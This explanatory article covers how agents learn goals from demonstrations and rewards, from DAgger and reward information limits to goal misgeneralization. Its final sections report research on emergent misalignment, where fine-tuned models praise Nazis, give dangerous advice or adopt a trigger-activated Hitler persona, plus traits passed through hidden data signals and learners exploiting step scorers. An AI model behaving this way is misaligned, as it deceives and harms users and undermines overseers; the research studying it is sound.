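# Teaching AI agents abstract goals through interaction with human instructors

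## What it means to teach an agent a goal

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions in an environment, such as one that controls a robot in a kitchen, one that plays a character in a video game, or a language model that operates a computer. Teaching an agent means changing how it chooses actions so that it does what someone wants. Researchers have mostly done this by giving the agent examples of correct actions or numerical scores. People also use examples and scores to teach each other, but they can use language too. They can name a goal, explain it in words the other person already knows, and later refer to it by name.

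Zheng, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Progressively Efficient Learning*, illustrate the difference with Alice, an expert programmer, who is teaching Bob, a novice. At first they share almost no technical vocabulary, so Alice shows Bob step by step how to write a program. He learns to write simple programs quickly this way, but the method would be impractical for a program of several thousand lines. Alice therefore starts to introduce terms, first "for loop" and then a function that checks whether a number is prime. Once Bob knows both, she can teach him to count the two-digit primes in one sentence, by telling him to write a for loop from 1 to 99 that calls the prime-checking function each time. Each new term builds on terms Bob already knows, and Alice's explanations get shorter while the programs get longer. Zheng and colleagues call this pattern progressively efficient communication.

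### The goal and the behaviour that achieves it

Suppose a small household robot has to switch on the lamp in the living room. The robot is the learner, and its instructor is the teacher, which in many experiments is a program standing in for a person. A state is everything that matters for the task at one moment, which here means where the robot and the lamp are and whether the lamp is on. A primitive action is the smallest step the robot can take, such as moving one square across the floor or pressing whatever is in front of it. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A demonstration is a record of the teacher doing the task, state by state and action by action, until the lamp is on. A reward is a number that scores what the robot did, such as 1 if the lamp comes on and 0 if it does not.

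In this example, the goal is for the lamp to be on. The route across the carpet is only a way to achieve it, and if someone moves the sofa, the route fails while the goal stays the same. Mininger and Laird (2018), in *Interactively Learning a Blend of Goal-Based and Procedural Tasks*, explain that a learner that knows the goal can search for its own way to achieve it, so it can cope with a different starting position or problems along the way. They also note that some tasks are hard to define as a condition to bring about (showing guests round the house might be one, since the order of the rooms is most of the task), and that a learner may know too little about its surroundings to plan. Their system therefore learns goals, procedures and mixtures of the two.

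Alice wants Bob to count the two-digit primes, but she tells him to loop from 1 to 99. That loop also counts 2, 3, 5 and 7, so it returns 25 instead of 21. Bob can start the loop at 10 without being told if he knows what Alice wants, but he will repeat her mistake if he has only her procedure.

In *Interaction for Task Instruction and Learning*, Thomaz, Lieven and colleagues use psychologists' terms to distinguish three ways a learner can copy someone. Mimicry copies the action, emulation gets the same result by other actions, and rational imitation copies with an understanding of why the other person acted as they did. Their example is a 2002 experiment by Gergely and colleagues, in which children watched a woman turn on a light with her head and then tried it themselves. When something covered her arms, the children used their hands, because they weren't restricted as she was. When her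 arms were free, they used their heads, presumably because they thought she had a reason for doing it that way. The children drew opposite conclusions from the same movement about whether it was part of the task.

### How a training episode runs

Imitation learning trains the policy on actions that a teacher shows to be correct. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the teacher demonstrates the task several times and a supervised learning algorithm fits a policy that predicts the teacher's action from the state. The learner does not act until training is over, so its examples include only states the teacher reached. If the robot then veers one square off the teacher's route, it may have no example to follow, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too and to take it further off.

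*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how mistakes can compound when an agent learns by imitating a teacher. Suppose a task has T steps, and the learner picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states the teacher visits. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the expected number of mistakes would be about Tε. But the first mistake can come at any step and spoil every step after it, so the expected number can reach T²ε. With an error rate of 1% over 50 steps, that means up to 25 mistakes instead of 0.5. The larger figure is a worst case, but in some problems the number of mistakes does grow with the square of T.

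Their remedy was an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which lets the learner make mistakes during training, when the teacher can still correct them. In the first round, the teacher demonstrates the task and the learner fits a policy to the demonstrations. In the next round, the learner acts, and the teacher labels each state the learner reached with the action the teacher would have taken there. The learner then fits a new policy to all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the designer keeps the policy that did best on validation data. The teacher can also choose some of the actions in the early rounds, so that a poor first policy does not fill the dataset with states a better one would never reach.

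With enough rounds, the learner's extra cost compared with the teacher grows roughly as uTε. Here ε is the error rate achievable on the states that the learner's own successive policies visit, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately. If a competent driver could get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong action ruins everything after it, as when a robot falls down the stairs, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for behavioural cloning.

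Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track floating in space, where a badly steered kart falls off. A human player supplied the correct steering for about 1,000 game images per lap. Behavioural cloning did not improve with more laps, because the player's laps were similar and didn't show how to recover from an error. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds of training, and never after 15. They saw the same thing in Super Mario Bros., where the teacher was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The planner always jumped well ahead of an obstacle, so a cloned policy that ended up against one had no example of how to get unstuck and often stayed there.

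These were simple linear controllers, but the lesson still holds. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) presents DAgger as the standard extension of behavioural cloning. *Representing expertise accelerates learning from pedagogical interaction data* (2026) reports a related effect in transformers, the type of network behind language models. Models trained on synthetic records of agents interacting on a spatial planning task performed better in situations that an expert acting alone would rarely meet, even though the models took no part in the interactions.

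In reinforcement learning, the learner acts without being shown the correct actions, receives a number from the environment or a teacher, and adjusts its policy to make high totals more likely. The robot with the lamp would wander about and get a 0 at the end of most episodes, until it pressed the switch by accident and got a 1. The number does not indicate which steps mattered. Zheng and colleagues describe such sparse rewards as a weak learning signal, which a learner needs many more episodes to use. The advantage is that people only need to recognise when the task has been done, not know how to do it.

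### Learning as communication

Zheng and colleagues propose viewing both DAgger-style imitation learning and reinforcement learning as conversations. Learner and teacher exchange signals to align their interpretations of a task, and learning is complete when they agree on what the task means. In imitation learning, the learner's attempt expresses its current interpretation, and the teacher's labels correct it. They agree when the teacher accepts a performance and proposes no further change. In reinforcement learning, the learner also expresses its interpretation through its attempts, but the teacher can answer only with a score.

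The teacher sees only the agent's behaviour, so agreement in this sense does not guarantee that the agent has learned the intended goal. If the lamp is the third object along the wall, a robot that has learned to press the third object will behave the same way as one that has learned to press the lamp, until someone rearranges the room.

Thomaz and colleagues draw a similar picture from research on human conversation. On their account, teacher and learner build up a common ground, which is what both take as shared about the relevant state of the world, what the learner knows about the task so far, and whose turn it is to act. Differences between their versions of this common ground prompt instruction, which brings the versions into line. Teaching therefore depends heavily on how much the two can express to each other.

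Nguyen (2023), in *Why is human-AI communication an important research topic?*, argues that rewards and action labels are not enough on their own because they restrict a user's ability to convey complex, abstract concepts that the same user could easily put into words. They may also give the agent an incomplete and ambiguous picture of what the teacher intends. He accepts that these signals, which researchers can collect or simulate in enormous quantities, have been effective for giving agents foundational knowledge, but he thinks they fall short later, when an agent has to learn what one particular person needs. He also admits that a richer medium makes the training objective less obvious. An agent can be trained to maximise rewards or match labels, but it is unclear what single quantity it should optimise when people may tell it anything. His dissertation, *Enriching Communication between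 Humans and AI Agents* (Nguyen, 2022), had already attempted a solution with a framework for learning from descriptions in ordinary language.

The joint paper with Zheng makes the complaint more precise, arguing that human language has three properties that standard imitation and reinforcement learning lack. Language is referential, meaning that its symbols can stand for things and ideas beyond the present moment, as when "bake pork" names a course of action that nobody has begun. It is productive, since speakers can build new terms out of existing ones, as Alice does for Bob. And people use it pragmatically, choosing and interpreting messages based on what the other party knows and wants. A primitive action such as moving one square left refers to nothing beyond itself, and the set of primitive actions does not grow as the learner learns. Scores have much the same limits.

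The third property depends largely on the first two. In a simulated world styled after the game Minecraft, a person who wants pork baked can say "bake pork", say "get coal, hit pig", or dictate every move. These requests differ in level of abstraction, which Zheng and colleagues measure by the number of primitive actions an expression stands for. A sensible speaker picks the level that suits the listener. An imitation learner has no such choice, since it can show what it understands by "bake pork" only by doing it.

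The criticism seems fair for the standard methods, and Zheng and colleagues apply it only to those. Hierarchical versions, in which teacher and learner also exchange the names of subtasks, partly fix the problem, though most allow only two levels. The problem also comes partly from what the training data leave out. Thomaz and colleagues note that people who demonstrate something to a learner slow down, point, and exaggerate the part that matters, but a dataset of states and correct actions doesn't include these pragmatic cues.

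Zheng and colleagues also draw on psychology to explain why a speaker would prefer one level of abstraction to another. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) proposed the principle of least collaborative effort, which holds that people in conversation try to minimise the total work speaker and listener do, from the first attempt to refer to something until both accept that the listener has understood. A speaker may therefore offer a phrase he knows to be inadequate and let the listener help complete it, whereas older theories of least effort predicted that he would use the shortest phrase that was sufficient by itself.

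Some evidence suggests that people are less considerate than this. Davies (2006) coded dialogues for how much effort speakers put into their utterances, and the results favored the principle of least individual effort over that of least collaborative effort. If that holds for people who instruct machines, a designer should not count on the teacher to find the wording that is easiest for the pair, and the learner will have to do more to reduce their joint effort. Zheng and colleagues gave the learner that aim in a method they named CEIL.

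### Interactive task learning

Interactive task learning, an older tradition in robotics, has the same aim. In *Framing the Problem of Interactive Task Learning*, Mitchell, Garrod and colleagues define its setting as a teacher and a learner who interact in a shared world. Their examples include teaching a robot to grasp an unfamiliar object and teaching a phone how to reach a friend in an emergency. Researchers in this tradition tend to make the structure of a task explicit from the start. Thomaz and colleagues describe tasks that break down into subtasks, and eventually into primitive actions. They suggest that different levels call for different teaching methods. Physically guiding the robot through the movement may be best for a primitive action, while words probably work better for a long task whose parts have to come in a certain order.

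Language models have since made it much easier for instructors and agents to converse. *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025) cites VAL, a system that uses them to learn procedures from conversation and organises these procedures into steps and substeps that the user can edit. The paper finds that such systems typically do not connect what they learn to continuous physical movement, or reason about timing when several agents work together.

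A model that understands instructions does not necessarily learn well from correction. According to *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026), the flagship models of early 2026 struggled to use corrective feedback on hard reasoning tasks. The researchers trained this skill by turning problems with checkable answers into multi-turn lessons in which the teacher had information that the model lacked. Models trained this way became much better at learning from the teacher's feedback. Training on mathematics problems also helped with coding, puzzles and navigating mazes.

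## How much a reward or a demonstration tells the learner

Rewards and demonstrations can be compared by how much information each contains, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Learning that an event with probability p has happened gives log₂(1/p) bits, so less likely events give more information. Picking out one of eight equally likely actions takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

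### The ceiling on a pass/fail reward

Suppose the robot with the lamp succeeds with probability p, and gets a 1 for success and a 0 for failure. A success carries log₂(1/p) bits and a failure log₂(1/(1 − p)). Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average information per attempt, known as the entropy of the reward:

H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

At p = 0.5 this comes to 1 bit, the most a pass/fail reward can carry. At p = 0.01, a success carries 6.6 bits, but it happens once in 100 attempts, and each failure carries only 0.014 bits because the robot was almost certain to fail. The average is about 0.08 bits, so the robot needs at least 12 attempts to collect one bit. The average is the same at p = 0.99 and zero at p = 0 or 1. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* describes this problem in language models that learn by comparing several attempts at the same question. If the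 attempts are all right or all wrong, the training signal vanishes.

John Schulman, in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), applied this kind of reasoning to policy-gradient methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms widely used on language models. After each attempt, these methods raise the probability of every action in it if the score was better than expected, and lower it if the score was worse. The update can change billions of numbers inside the model, but only the gap between the actual and expected score depends on what the teacher rewards, because the model produced the attempt from its own policy. If that gap can take B different values, an episode yields at most log₂ B bits, no matter how long the episode or how large the model. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post that works through the proofs, compares the update to a long, complicated lever and the reward to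 the small force that moves it.

The same post derives a tighter limit for repeated attempts at one problem. In a simplified model where each problem has a single right answer, K attempts give at most log₂(K + 1) bits in total, because at most one of the answers tried can be right. So 32 attempts give at most about 5 bits, rather than 32.

Schulman does not claim that all reinforcement learning is limited to one bit per episode. Some algorithms also train the agent to predict what it will observe, and they could extract much more from an episode. A robot that bumps into the sofa can learn where the sofa is, whatever its reward. But this teaches it only about the room, and it must still learn what the teacher wants done there from the reward alone.

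If reinforcement learning delivers so little information, a small number of adjustable values should be enough to hold it. Schulman tested this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small add-on, or adapter. The smallest standard adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, has about 3 million adjustable values. Schulman trained on roughly 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, or 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. The smallest adapter did as well as training the whole model. In supervised training on large datasets, small adapters did worse than full training once they ran out of capacity.

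The results fit the argument but are only a loose test of it. Schulman cites earlier work showing that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, which would let the adapter store 6 million bits. That would have been enough even if each attempt had taught the model 18 bits.

Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares reinforcement learning with pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text. Each token carries at most about 16 bits of information, since there are about 100,000 possible tokens. Ord estimates 3 bits for most of training, because the model can already guess much from context. A model learning to reason by reinforcement might write 10,000 tokens before it gets one pass/fail verdict, and Ord guesses it could write a million on long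 agent tasks. He concludes that reinforcement learning provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour of computing than pretraining.

He suspects that reinforcement learning makes a model very good at the tasks it trains on but adds little elsewhere. Pretraining, by contrast, taught models thousands of things nobody had specifically aimed for. The bit count alone cannot show whether he is right, because it gives only an upper limit on what a model could learn.

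### What a demonstration spends its bits on

A demonstration can give the learner many bits of information. Suppose, for illustration, that baking pork in the Minecraft-like world takes 68 steps, with 8 primitive actions available at each step. A learner with no idea which action to take would get 3 bits from each step, so the whole demonstration would give it at most 68 × 3 = 204 bits. A learner that already gave each correct action a 90% chance would get only 0.15 bits per step, or about 10 bits in total.

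Suppose the teacher and learner share names for 32 tasks, including "bake pork". Naming that task takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits.

The demonstration takes 40 times as many bits because most of them describe movement in one layout. Much of the sequence would be wrong if the pig started three squares further away.

*sft v rl* offers a way to estimate how much of the information in a demonstration concerns the task. If a fraction α of the learner's own attempts would succeed, then under simplifying assumptions a correct example carries log₂(1/α) bits about what counts as success. Suppose one in a million random sequences of 68 actions would bake the pork, and the teacher picks evenly among those that work. Then about 20 of the demonstration's 204 bits concern the task, and the other 184 record which successful sequence the teacher chose. Those 20 bits are still much more than a reward provides, but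 the learner gets them from one demonstration only because the teacher already knows how to bake pork. The learner would need about a million attempts to find a success by itself, so it would again get very little information per attempt.

The 5 bits that pick one of 32 terms are useful only if the learner already knows that term. If it has never learned to bake pork, it cannot act on the name. The teacher can then use terms the learner does know, such as "get coal, hit pig", which takes 10 bits if both are among the 32. If no known terms describe the task, the teacher has to go back to demonstrations.

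A fair comparison has to include the bits used to teach the term. If that takes 20 demonstrations, the teacher uses up to 4,080 bits. Each later use of the name saves 199 bits over dictating the steps, so the total saving exceeds the bits used in teaching after 21 uses. By this measure, a task that comes up twice isn't worth naming unless the name also helps the learner pick up other tasks.

### Few bits, well aimed

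If reinforcement learning is as inefficient as Ord's comparison suggests, it is unclear why it has worked so well on language models.

A reward carries few bits, but they arguably concern the right thing. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting every token, and most tokens have little to do with whether the model can complete a particular task. Ord concedes this, giving the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board as an example of information with very limited value. Bits measure how much a signal reduces uncertainty, not whether reducing it is useful. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) accordingly treats what information an agent should seek and retain as questions for the agent's designer.

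*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to demonstrations. A demonstration doesn't mark which of its details matter, so a learner trained to reproduce it has to treat them all as equally important. A learner trained with rewards attempts the same problem many times. Over those attempts, the effects of details that correlate with success add up, while the effects of other details tend to cancel out. If the robot sometimes passes to the left of the sofa and sometimes to the right, and gets a 1 whenever it presses the switch, training will reinforce pressing the switch rather than passing on a particular side.

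They tested this with adapters far smaller than Schulman's. They trained 13 numbers of 16 bits each, or 208 bits in total, for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, using 7,500 school mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while training on worked solutions raised it to only 83%. With 120 numbers, the scores were 95% and 84%. The model made about 90,000 attempts during reinforcement learning, so it retained far less than one bit per attempt.

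208 bits are probably too few to teach a model arithmetic. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as longer answers. Llama models gained much less from adapters this small, and the Qwen models' pretraining data may have included similar problems. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, since the paper elsewhere reports a score of 88.2% for the same untrained model, taken from another group's evaluation. All the experiments were in mathematics.

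So a few bits of relevant information can be enough to bring out something a learner can nearly do already, but they help much less when the learner starts from nothing. Schulman notes that a policy learns nothing from a reward it never earns, and a household robot that presses things at random may almost never earn one. The bits are also relevant only to the extent that the reward reflects the intended goal, and several different goals can fit the same rewards.

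### Rewards for each step

A more direct way to tell the learner more is to give more feedback on each attempt. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) distinguishes outcome supervision, in which the learner sees what happened at each step but not whether it was right, from process supervision, which adds a right-or-wrong label for each step. In the pork example, step labels raise the maximum information from 1 bit to 68, and a label on every fourth step would give 17. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) counts preferences between two complete attempts as outcome supervision. Each preference carries at most one bit for the pair.

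Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes a method in which a small model writes an answer and a stronger model grades each token by how likely it would have been to write the same one. The article compares this feedback to a chess coach grading each of a player's own moves. Without a coach, the player can learn only from wins and losses or from a grandmaster's games. The method resembles DAgger, except that the teacher grades the learner's actions instead of supplying corrected ones.

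In one example, the small model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The heaviest penalties fell on the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning, and the wrong final answer received no penalty because it followed from that reasoning.

To measure how much dense feedback speeds up learning, Thinking Machines trained a model by reinforcement learning, then used it to grade a fresh copy of the original model. The copy reached the same level in under 10 training steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and total computing fell by a factor of 50 to 100. This is good evidence that dense feedback speeds up learning, but only when a capable teacher already exists, and here reinforcement learning was needed to produce that teacher.

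Without such a teacher, developers often train a separate model to score the steps. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that these scorers can be biased and badly calibrated, and that learners can exploit their errors to score well without doing good work. A reliable check on the final answer is harder to exploit. Scoring errors also quickly reduce the extra information that step labels provide. If half the steps are right and the scorer judges each one correctly 60% of the time, with random errors, a label carries only 0.03 bits, and all 68 labels together carry about 2 bits. Systematic errors would be worse, because the learner would learn them.

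Rewards for outcomes can also teach a model something about individual steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded models only for their final verdict on whether a piece of work was correct, but the models also got better at finding the first wrong step. On records of agents at work, two reasoning models improved by 5.4 and 4.5 points and a third model by 2.5. These gains were smaller and less even than in mathematics, because agents often fail by leaving something out or exploring without result. For example, a robot may fail to switch on a lamp because it never enters the living room, even though no single move was clearly wrong.

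### Whether these signals are low-level

Zheng and colleagues claim that imitation and reinforcement learning support only "low-level, inefficient forms of communication". Counting the bits supports the claim of inefficiency, but for different reasons. A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit. A demonstration can carry hundreds, but most of them describe details that the teacher may not care about.

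The term "low-level" describes demonstrations better than rewards. A demonstration consists of primitive actions, and more demonstrations only supply more of them. A reward for switching on a lamp depends only on the result, so in that sense it is more abstract than any demonstration. But a teacher can use a reward only to confirm or reject what the learner has tried, not to propose a goal the learner has not yet reached.

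The count is not evidence that an agent needs ordinary language, because any 32 symbols could carry the 5-bit message, even numbered buttons, provided that teacher and learner both knew what each one stood for. The saving comes from the knowledge they already share, and establishing that shared knowledge is the hard part.

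## Why the same rewards and demonstrations fit many goals

The smallest version of the lamp task has two states, lamp off and lamp on, and two actions. Pressing the switch changes the state, and waiting leaves it unchanged. The teacher presses when the lamp is off and waits when it is on. The learner has to work out from this what the teacher is trying to achieve. Researchers call this problem inverse reinforcement learning because it works backwards from a policy to a reward. Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000 that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour.

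### Two states, many rewards

Suppose each step earns r_on if the lamp is on and r_off if it is off, and a reward one step later counts for γ times as much, where γ is slightly below 1. When the lamp is off, the teacher could press now, or wait one step and then press. The two plans differ only at the next step, when the lamp is either on or still off. Pressing now is therefore better by

γ(r_on − r_off)

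When the lamp is on, pressing the switch and then pressing it again to undo the mistake loses the same amount of reward. So the teacher's behaviour is optimal whenever r_on is at least as large as r_off. The two rewards could be 1 and 0, 1,000 and 0, or −3 and −4. They could also both be 0, because every behaviour would then earn the same reward. More demonstrations would not rule out any of these rewards, because they would only repeat the same two choices.

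Some of these differences are harmless. If the lamp is all that matters, a robot with rewards of 1,000 and 0 will act exactly like one with rewards of 1 and 0. The two could act differently once they have to weigh the lamp against something else, such as letting a child sleep.

Another goal also fits because of how the house is wired. If the lamp is on exactly when the switch is up, a reward for light and a reward for a raised switch have the same values in both states, so the learner cannot work out from anything that happens in this house which one the teacher wants. When the bulb burns out, a robot that has learned to keep the switch up will leave it up and do nothing to restore the light.

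*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses two terms from Amin and Singh for these cases. Representational unidentifiability concerns rewards that rank all policies the same way, such as two that differ only in scale. Experimental unidentifiability concerns rewards for which the best behaviour differs somewhere, but not in any situation the learner has seen.

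Skalse and colleagues gave a more general account in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), and *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) adopts their approach. They treat the teacher as a function f that turns a reward into a policy. If the true reward is R*, the learner sees only f(R*), so it cannot rule out any other reward R for which f(R) = f(R*). How much the learner can find out about the true reward depends on f, which describes how the teacher gets from a goal to actions.

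### The coin at the end of the level

An agent trained by reinforcement learning receives the reward directly but can still learn the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues showed this in CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin. They trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. Getting the coin and getting to the right-hand end therefore earned the same reward on every level.

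Then they put the coin in random places. The agent still competently reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its designers rewarded.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more often than a simple program that only ever moved or jumped to the right. That program got the coin 55.50% of the time because the coin was often on the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the small difference.

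The agent might have learned to head for the wall rather than to reach the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases. But the agent also had a second network, which estimated how much reward was still to come, and its estimates were highest just before the wall. Whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to these estimates. Training on a single reward had left the agent's two networks with different wrong goals.

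In another experiment, an agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in the training data favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network and the way it learned. It is also unclear whether the gem was the wrong choice, since the reward was consistent with both reaching something yellow and reaching a line.

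Langosco and colleagues found that the CoinRun agent was much more likely to pursue the coin if they placed it randomly in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a later replication in which spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Both remedies depend on knowing which wrong goal to rule out, which is easier once someone has watched the agent run past a coin.

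Armstrong and colleagues tried to have the learner list the possible goals itself. Their algorithm compared images from the new levels with images from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could then look at a typical image for each and choose between them. When the coin was chosen, and after some further training on the new levels, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of both candidates, without asking anyone, got it in 65.42%. The company that owns the algorithm has not published it, so these figures need independent confirmation. If they hold up, a person's single choice between two options identified the intended goal when 200 million steps of reward had not, but only because the algorithm had already narrowed the possible goals to two.

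### A broad lesson from narrow examples

The CoinRun agent had learned only from its game, whereas language models start a task with far more knowledge. Since 2025, researchers have found that these models can generalize surprisingly broadly from narrow examples.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) revisits a 2025 finding by Betley and others. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further on a smaller dataset) using programming requests answered with insecure code. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on secure answers to the same requests did not cause it.

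The examples fit at least two lessons, and nobody told the model which one to learn. One is to leave security holes in programs, and another is to be the sort of assistant that would harm its users.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect well beyond code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and paired them with either correct or incorrect answers. Only training on the incorrect answers produced broad misalignment. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

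Wang and colleagues then replaced the written answers with a reward. The learner was o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. It wrote its own answers, and another model gave higher scores to inaccurate ones. Broad misalignment appeared again, although a score carries far less information than a written answer. They infer that this trait is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

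They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features. From 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 whose activity rose after training on the incorrect answers, and tested the effect of strengthening or weakening each one. The most influential feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model many characters, some of them unpleasant, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, along with that character's other habits.

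Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). They raised the rate of misaligned answers in a well-behaved model to as much as 62% by strengthening individual features. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with the features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

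*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues against anthropomorphic explanations of emergent misalignment, such as those based on characters. It proposes studying the effect as ordinary generalisation from training data, given what the original model already represents. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. This result would fit either explanation, and under both, the outcome depends heavily on what the model learned before fine-tuning.

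The size of the effect is harder to measure. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that such rates change substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold, and that they don't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

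Even with that uncertainty, these results suggest that low-level signals can teach more than low-level behaviour. The training data need not contain anything a person would recognise as the trait the model learns. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes training a model on sequences of numbers written by a misaligned model. The new model could become misaligned too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

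The examples did not give the designers control over which abstraction the model learned. The resulting misalignment was also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on correct health advice. After 35 training steps, only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned.

### The same examples with a reason attached

If examples leave the goal open, a sentence of explanation might settle it. Betley's group had already tried this with the insecure code. They kept the model's answers but rewrote the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. A model trained on this version gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. The group hypothesized that the new requests made it possible to explain the insecure code without assuming bad intentions.

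In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a general technique. Before fine-tuning, they add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the trait they don't want the model to learn. They remove the instruction for testing. In their simplest experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training instruction was "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English during testing but still often used capitals. When the training instruction asked for capitals, the model answered in Spanish without capitals.

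The same method reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, on cheating at tasks, and on unpopular tastes in art and music, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Even the unpopular tastes produced some misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples lowered misalignment in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong instructions of this kind cut the misalignment rate of three smaller models from around 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

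The content of the instruction mattered. For insecure code, Tan and colleagues compared an instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code with a nearly identical placebo that did not mention them. Only the first worked. They suggest that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, so the model is under less pressure to change its general behavior.

Another of their experiments shows how much this depends on what the learner already knows. They first trained a model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob", and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then trained it on Spanish answers written in capitals. Telling it that it was Bob protected it against picking up Spanish about as well as naming the language did. Telling it that it was Alice protected it less well against picking up capitals, and they could not explain why.

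Later tests make it doubtful that the model now understands why its teacher wanted the behaviour. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that even an arbitrary sentence can stop a trait from spreading if it appears in every training example. The model learns to show the trait only when that sentence is present. This can also happen with meaningful instructions, so part of their apparent benefit may not depend on their meaning.

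Dubiński and colleagues found the hidden misalignment by making their test questions look more like the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 seven times on the insecure code meant for legitimate purposes. Misalignment was close to zero on the standard questions but averaged 7.1% when the same questions were wrapped in a request for class materials. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both conditions. GPT-4o showed almost none of this effect.

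In one experiment, GPT-4.1 models were trained on some ordinary data and 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, each harmless on its own, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The models then gave Hitler as their name in 31% of tests that used the same answer format. When the training examples also included an instruction to adopt an unexpected character while roleplaying, the persona almost disappeared from tests without that instruction. It returned in nearly 100% of tests with the instruction, and at substantial rates when the instruction was *never* to adopt an unexpected character. A model that had learned the instruction's meaning should not respond this way to its opposite. However, the rates varied a lot between training runs, and when a different instruction was used in training, only very similar wording brought the persona back.

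*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar problem when an invented word replaces the English instruction. Negating the word often still brought out the bad behaviour. The word was meant to explain the behaviour, but it seems to have become at least partly a trigger for it.

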